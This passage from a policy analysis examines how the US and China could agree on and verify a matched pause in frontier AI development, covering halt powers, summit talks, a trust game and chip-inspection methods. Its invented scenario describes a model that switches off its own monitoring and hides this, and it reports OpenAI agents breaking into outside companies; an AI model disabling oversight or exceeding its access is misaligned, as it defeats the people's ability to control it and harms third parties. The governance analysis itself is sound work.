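| **China:** Zhou Hui's proposal, not law | Unsettled | State Council | Development or deployment of a specific technology | Unsettled | Unsettled |
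| **US:** SAFE AI Act outline, not law | Developers, through incident reports | Federal government | A dangerous model | Unsettled | Unsettled, probably the courts |
| **China:** Emergency Response Law | Officials, if someone tells them | Local governments, State Council | Equipment, premises, electricity | Hours or days | Courts, in theory |
| **UK:** committee's proposal, not law | AISI, with new access rights | Government or a regulator | Deployment in Britain | Unsettled | Unsettled |
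| **China:** Interim Measures | CAC inspectors | CAC | An existing public service | Days | Courts, in theory |

The British committee is asking for a power that the CAC already has over public chatbots, so halts to public release are the easiest to match. Halts to training are much harder to match. California's recommendations come closest to covering training and internal use, and their nearest Chinese counterpart is a legal scholar's proposal.

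### Where the halts would not meet

Suppose California's recommendations became law and the state stopped its developers from training more capable models, and China responded by freezing new filings. Both governments could announce a pause, but Chinese developers would still be training. If Beijing instead stopped its six leading developers from training while Washington only blocked new releases, American companies could keep improving their models internally.

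Even identical rules would affect the two industries differently. Under a ban on publishing model weights, Chinese developers would lose much of their influence abroad, while the leading American companies, which rarely publish theirs, would lose little. A halt to new paid services would probably hurt the American companies more.

The two governments would also disagree about when a pause should begin. Suppose Chinese developers are five months behind, roughly the middle of the range of estimates from independent tests. An American model reaches a dangerous level of ability on 1 March, and a Chinese model would reach it on 1 August. The governments agree to pause until 1 September.

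| Rule | What Chinese developers do | Gap on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops training on 1 March | Stop five months short of the dangerous level | About five months |
| Nobody trains past the dangerous level | Continue until 1 August, then stop | None |

The first rule preserves the American lead, and the second lets China catch up. Washington would probably insist on the first and Beijing on the second, although each could call its own proposal fair. A limit on training compute would act much like the second rule, because it would stop the developers with the largest runs first.

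Governments on both sides already use compute thresholds, which might make this part of a deal easier because negotiators could use the same unit of measurement. But the threshold in China's draft export controls is ten times the EU's, and neither one limits training, so negotiators would still have to write that rule themselves.

An American developer could also ask a judge to suspend a shutdown order within days. If the judge agreed while Chinese companies were still obeying their own order, China would be pausing alone, and its officials would have to decide whether the US government had broken its promise or lost in court. In China, the greater risk is that officials would quietly relax an unpublished instruction.

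A California order could apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have their headquarters in the state. But California could not negotiate a matched pause with Beijing, because the US Constitution bars states from making treaties. Only the federal government could offer a binding deal. The European Commission can restrict American and Chinese models in the European market under the same rule, but developers from both countries would continue to train elsewhere.

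### Amodei's plan and the Chinese reply

On 12 September 2026, two weeks before Xi Jinping visited Washington, Amodei published another essay. He argued that the AI industry had to slow itself down, and that slowing development worldwide would eventually require cooperation with China. He also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against chip smuggling, distillation, and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

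Amodei was open about the purpose of these restrictions. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger. If the measures worked, he expected them to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period he considered most important geopolitically.

Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) appeared within two days. The state-run newspaper quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, who called Amodei's argument contradictory because Amodei sought China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher and former colleague of Amodei, said technology companies have a short-term incentive to exaggerate AI's dangers because this raises their political importance and valuations.

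Xiao Qian, vice dean of Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, told the paper that Anthropic faced growing competition from Chinese open models and that Amodei wanted to protect his company's advantage. Her reaction may matter most for a pause because she works close to the people most likely to support a matched pause in China.

The government's own position on the essay is less clear. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the commerce ministry had called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". This may be a mistake, because the Global Times report that Stan cites dates the ministry's comments to several days before the essay and describes them as a response to American accusations of distillation.

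The Chinese critics have a reasonable case. If the plan worked as intended, China would lose ground for several years and then be invited to slow down. By then it would have less to bargain with, and a pause could make its disadvantage permanent. Chinese leaders who already believe that rich countries want to stop latecomers from catching up could read Amodei's forecast as an admission of that aim.

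Amodei's argument also makes sense from an American point of view, because a country can risk slowing down only if its rival isn't about to overtake it. A two-year lead would give American developers much more time for safety work than they have now. Anthropic has itself postponed its next training run, and Amodei did not claim that the United States could manage the risks alone.

The two sides disagree mainly about the order of events. Amodei wants the restrictions to come first so that America can slow down safely, but his Chinese critics see those restrictions as a reason not to cooperate later. In a negotiated deal, Washington could ease chip controls in return for a halt that it could verify. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis of the May summit, describes chips as the most readily verifiable test of both governments'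 sincerity in their AI talks.

Offering China chips might not achieve much, though. In May the US Commerce Department reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Beijing has held back most imports. China is unlikely to stop training in exchange for chips it is already turning down. Stronger chips or chipmaking equipment would be a more attractive offer, but a much harder one for an American president to make.

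Washington has since moved towards the restrictions Amodei wanted, tightening its curbs on chips and remote access three days before Trump met Xi in November.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two countries' presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office in 2025, the talks stalled and a planned second round never took place.

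Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived them. China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between the governments. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither side's official summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would deliver.

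Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave the clearest account of what Washington wanted. He described a protocol on best practices that would keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Both governments can support that aim without limiting their own programmes. But the easiest way for criminals to get a capable model is to download open weights, so strict rules would mainly restrict Chinese developers.

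Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng prepared the next summit in New York on 20 September. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reported that they discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026), from China's state news agency, treats AI as part of their economic and trade consultations. Unlike the safety institutes, trade officials can offer concessions on chips or tariffs, but they would need help judging whether a model was dangerous.

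After the Washington summit later that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost the same except that the American one refers to "super intelligence". This is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the channel doesn't appear to be limited to systems smarter than people.

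The announcement left out most of what a pause would need. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the governments would have to tell each other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) found no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Trump said he wanted to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026).

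In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would make it easier to agree that a model was dangerous. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert.

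Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. It mentions no pause, shared threshold or common test. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

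The main result on AI concerned the military. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This limits how armed forces use AI, but not how capable a model developers may build. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

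BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders reached a broader agreement on AI safety in Shenzhen. Neither the Chinese account nor AsiaOne's report mentions such an agreement, so the claim is doubtful. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs to test relations.

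The European Union and Britain have no part in this dialogue. The British committee has started collecting evidence for a global convention on AI safety and security, which Britain could promote when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. A convention could bring in European governments, but it would probably take far too long to negotiate to help with a model that was already dangerous.

### One matched pause, step by step

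An invented case illustrates how the present arrangements might work in an emergency. On Monday 5 April 2027, an American developer finds that Juniper, an unreleased model it uses for AI research, has switched off its own monitoring and hidden the fact. The engineers suspect that a common training method, which Chinese developers also use, caused this.

| Day | Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
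| 1 to 3 | Confirm the danger | Developer, CAISI | – |
| 4 | Send the alert | Treasury, White House | Probably He Lifeng's staff |
| 5 to 10 | Test Chinese models | CAISI shares its method | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT |
| 11 to 20 | Agree what stops | Trump, advised by Treasury | Politburo Standing Committee, advised by He and the ministries |
| 21 | Give the orders | Developers by consent, or a new emergency law | MIIT and CAC summon the developers |
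| 22 to 110 | Check compliance | CAISI, intelligence agencies | MIIT, CAC, intelligence agencies |
| 111 | Restart | CAISI advises, the president decides | Testers advise, the Standing Committee decides |

The first three days could go well, because CAISI has experienced testers and the developer wants to understand the problem. The alert is less certain, because American officials might delay it for fear of revealing how Juniper works or showing Beijing that a leading American company was in trouble. Treasury could plausibly send it, since Bessent negotiated the channel, but neither government has named the people who would handle a warning.

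He Lifeng's staff would then need experts to interpret the alert. CnAISDA could put them in touch with its members, but it couldn't order tests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could quickly examine published Chinese models, but the models most like Juniper would be inside companies that don't have to give the lab access. If the lab found nothing, Chinese officials might conclude that the problem came from a mistake by Juniper's developer. They might also suspect that the alert was a trick to slow China down.

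The pause would be most likely to fail between days 11 and 20. Each government would want the starting rule that suited its own developers, and Beijing might also ask for relief from the November chip curbs. Neither government has a definition of an equivalent halt ready, and developers would keep training while the two sides argued. Trump would have to accept limits on American companies after saying that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi would have to explain why Chinese companies should stop over a fault in an American model.

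Issuing the orders would be easier, at least in China, where officials could summon six companies in a day. Without an emergency law from Congress, Washington would have to rely on developers' consent. That might be enough, given that OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training for safety reasons in 2026. But if one leading American developer refused, the deal could end.

The two governments could reduce the risk of failure by agreeing now on a short automatic hold. For 14 days after an alert, developers in both countries would stop all training runs that had passed 10^26 FLOP and keep new weights private. The hold would cover most of the negotiations and delay each side by less than a tenth of the five-month gap in the earlier example. American developers would have to consent in advance, and Chinese officials would first need a list of large runs.

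If the full pause took effect, the governments would still have to agree on how to end it. They could set an end date, but the fault might not be fixed by then. They could wait for a safety test that both accepted, but either side could then block the restart by disputing the result. A 30-day pause that both had to renew would keep either side from blocking the restart indefinitely, but either government could end the pause by not renewing it.

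Developers would also prepare for the restart. A company that installed new chips during the pause could train much faster afterwards, and the country that had added more computing power would gain an advantage even if both countries had obeyed the rules. Negotiators would therefore have to decide whether companies could keep building data centres during the pause.

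## How outsiders could tell whether China had stopped

A matched pause would not last long if either government thought the other was cheating. Outsiders could tell fairly quickly whether Chinese companies had stopped releasing models, but they have no reliable way to tell whether those companies had stopped training them. Inspections could detect some of that training, though much of the necessary equipment is still at the pilot stage.

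### Why each side has to believe the other

US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether America should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). A small game with invented numbers illustrates the problem. China and the United States each choose whether to stop, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives China's gains and losses, and the American ones mirror them.

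| | The US stops | The US goes on |
|---|---|---|
| China stops | 6 | −4 |
| China goes on | 2 | 0 |

Both countries do best if both stop. But if Beijing expects Washington to go on, it should go on too, because 0 is better than −4. If Beijing thinks the United States will stop with probability p, its expected results are:

Stop: 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4

Go on: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p

Stopping is the better choice when 10p − 4 is greater than 2p, that is, when p is above one half. At 60 percent confidence, stopping is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1.2. At 40 percent, stopping is worth 0 and continuing is worth 0.8.

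Game theorists call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence has this structure because both countries would prefer that nobody build a system that might start a war or escape control.

The result depends on how much a country could gain by going on alone. If that gain were 8 instead of 2, China would do better by going on even if it were certain that America would stop, because it would get only 6 by stopping too. The same is true of any gain above 6, so no assurance about American behaviour would be enough. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going on whatever the other does.

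Inspections could still help by reducing the expected gain from cheating. If they had a 50 percent chance of exposing a secret programme early enough for the other country to resume and cancel the gain, the expected gain would fall from 8 to 4. China would again prefer to stop if it were more than two-thirds sure that the United States would stop too.

During a long pause, outsiders would have less and less time to respond to a secret programme. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme could move faster later in the pause. After two years, catching up would take less than six months.

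In Gan's main example, the two countries can sustain the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The results depend on assumed payoffs and growth rates, but they strengthen the case for limiting new data centres during a pause.

### What outsiders can see now

| Sign | Does it reveal a stop in release? | Does it reveal a stop in training? |
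|---|---|---|
| CAC filing lists | Partly, and up to two months late | No |
| New models and weights | Yes, within weeks or months | Only indirectly, and much later |
| Statements by listed companies | Usually | Sometimes |
| Chip purchases | No | No |
| Satellite and power data | No | Only if a whole site shuts down |
| Foreign intelligence and whistleblowers | Yes | Sometimes |

An empty CAC list would suggest that no new services were launching, but a backlog would look the same. Developers might still be upgrading models under old filings. The list could also keep growing after the six leading developers had halted, because other companies file most of the services on it.

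A halt to publishing weights is the easiest kind of halt to check, because anyone can see whether DeepSeek has posted a new model. But releases are a poor guide to training, since a model that comes out in March may have finished training in December. A company could keep releasing models for months after it stopped training, or keep training while it released nothing. If it published a much stronger model a week after a six-month training pause ended, it probably kept training during the pause, but its rivals would find out only after the pause was over.

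Listed companies have to tell investors something about their plans. In November, for example, Tencent's president discussed how American restrictions would affect the company's training. Spending figures are less informative. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, as Chan told a US House committee in April 2026, but that money could pay for running chatbots as well as training. Unlisted companies disclose less, and outsiders sometimes depend on leaks. In August, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder discussed the company's computing power and training in unusual detail.

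Trade records can expose hidden chip purchases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But a company that had stopped training would still need chips to serve its customers, so its purchases would show how much it could train later, not whether it had stopped.

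### What satellites miss

Analysts can learn a lot about a data centre from overhead images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. The researchers judged that buildings were operating because they could see water vapour, parked cars and blurred colours on the cooling fans, which showed that the fans were turning. They also used a local government notice to help estimate when the next building would open.

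The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but can't show the chips or the activity inside. Thermal images might show whether a site is running, but not whether it is training a new model, because running a chatbot for users also produces heat.

A training run could also start and finish between observations of a site. If all of Horinger's chips could work together as efficiently as those in the earlier 145-day example, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days, and Epoch AI's dated observations of the site in 2026 are as much as ten weeks apart. Governments can take pictures far more often, but the pictures would still show only that the data centre was operating.

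Power records would help outsiders find large data centres, which use a lot of electricity day and night. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, and China's state-owned grid companies hold the records. Outsiders could be fairly confident that training had stopped only if a whole data centre shut down, which would also take any chatbots running there offline.

Public tracking of China is also sparse. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database are Chinese, which it attributes to the limits of open sources.

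Spies and whistleblowers could reveal whether frontier development was continuing in secret. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But China already requires leading AI staff to get approval for foreign travel, and an engineer who contacted a foreign government would take an enormous risk. Washington might also be unable to show Beijing its evidence without exposing the source.

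### What inspectors could check

Researchers have proposed checks modelled partly on nuclear inspections. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues. Under it, governments would declare their clusters of AI chips and accept continuous monitoring of them. Inspectors would measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off.

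An auditor could also check for undeclared training runs by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, a proposal described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be running undeclared training. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which would help protect company secrets.

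| Method | What it would check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of declared sites | The number and type of chips | Possible now, if governments agree |
| Cameras and guarded entrances | Whether anyone adds or removes chips | Less than two years |
| Location checks on exported chips | Where foreign chips are | Nvidia has built a version |
| Network recorders and rerun work | Whether chips did what the operator declared | Pilots on server racks |
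| Puzzles and other reports from chips | Whether chips are busy with undeclared work | Still in development |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, provides the estimate for cameras and entrances. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had built technology to verify where its chips are. The engineering firm Amodo is testing network recorders on a single rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team trying to defeat its equipment on racks of H100s. Both tests are useful, but neither shows that the methods would work across 81,000 chips at a hostile site.

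Staff at the leading American developers seem to agree that the tools aren't ready. In a July 2026 statement, they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", Fortune (2026) reported.

A ban on internal use would be harder to check than a ban on training. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models fit into about one terabyte, so a company could keep a copy on a portable drive. Even if the company deleted every copy, it could not prove that it had done so.

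### Finding the sites nobody declared

Inspectors can check only the sites they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because sites that large need big cooling systems. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from this single study and assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

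A short pause would be easier to protect against cheating than a long one. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 hidden chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cheat would need about 32,000 chips and more than 30 megawatts to reach it during a 90-day pause, which would be much harder to hide in one place. The cheat could split the work between smaller sites, or improve an existing model, which would take less computing power. But a pause of a few months would make it difficult to train a new model from scratch in secret, and the agreement would expire before computing power had grown much.

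Insiders could help find hidden sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests they would still be useful if a country spread its training across many places, because running so many sites would require many accomplices. Suppliers of cooling equipment and generators might also notice unusual orders.

### Chinese chips, smuggled chips and rented chips

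China would be especially hard to inspect because its computing power comes from many sources. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Likely range | Who would have records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Foreign sellers |
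| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Almost nobody |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Chinese manufacturers |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Cloud companies |

Location checks built into American chip exports wouldn't cover chips made in China. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments can track new AI chips because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones. But inspectors would need access to SMIC's factories to count Huawei's chips. Each side might also suspect that the other's chips were sending false reports. The fingerprinting proposal that quotes Vance is meant to solve this by recording all data entering and leaving a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. It isn't designed to find undeclared clusters.

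Smuggled chips are the most likely to stay hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated their number at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The difference between this estimate and ChinaTalk's is about two and a half times the capacity of Horinger. Owners would have good reason not to declare these chips, because declaring them could help American prosecutors find their suppliers. An agreement might therefore have to include an amnesty.

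Rented capacity should be easier for Washington to check, because much of it is in friendly countries. Tencent, for example, had access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud company, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026). But none of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity served Chinese firms. A rule requiring them to identify customers and report large training runs would provide much of this information. Because of network delays, ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, but Tencent's warning that the new restrictions would probably affect its training schedules suggests that at least some do.

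Military sites may be impossible to inspect fully. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) found that at least 88 of 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres had documented ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. Civilian sites can also have military customers. C4ADS (2026) reported that in Xinjiang, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Telecom runs at least four data centres and serves organisations that count as military or intelligence agencies.

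Beijing could refuse inspectors access to military sites even if it had stopped training there. The draft treaty would allow different methods for sensitive sites, such as checking that the chips have no power. That would work only if the armed forces were willing to declare the sites and do without the chips.

### What Beijing could see of an American halt

Chinese officials would find American data centres easier to locate than outsiders find Chinese ones. Epoch AI's database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, mostly in the United States, according to its *Methodology*. American companies usually need air-quality permits for their generators, and local governments often publish the applications. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at an xAI data centre that had permits for 15. But even when Epoch AI can measure a site, it often can't tell which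 company is using it, or for what.

Beijing would face the same problem in checking whether American companies had stopped training. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside companies, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Chinese officials had little evidence of the pause beyond his statement. They also can't download the leading American models to see whether a new version has appeared, because the companies rarely publish the weights.

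An American halt would be easier to verify than a Chinese one in some ways. A formal shutdown order would probably become public, especially if a company challenged it in court, whereas Chinese officials often give instructions privately. American engineers can also speak to reporters or Congress at less risk than Chinese engineers would face for speaking out.

China might learn more by spying. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a 2025 report that found neither American data centres nor AI developers secure enough to stop a foreign government from stealing model weights. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration shelved a draft rule in early 2026 that would have restricted sales of Chinese equipment to American data centres. If Washington tightened security during a pause, Beijing could lose some of this information when it most needed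 reassurance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that American secrecy could prevent China from seeing that the United States was building very advanced AI.

The difference in computing power would make Beijing's problem worse. ChinaTalk cites an estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, of which China can use about an eighth. If American companies controlled 15 million, hiding 5 percent would give them 750,000, more than a quarter of China's total, while hiding the same share of China's would give Beijing only 140,000. Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

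Equal inspection rules would therefore leave Beijing with the larger risk, so it could reasonably ask for stricter checks on American sites. Washington would then have to let Chinese or neutral inspectors into data centres that also serve American businesses and perhaps the armed forces. It might resist this as strongly as Beijing would resist inspections of its own military sites.
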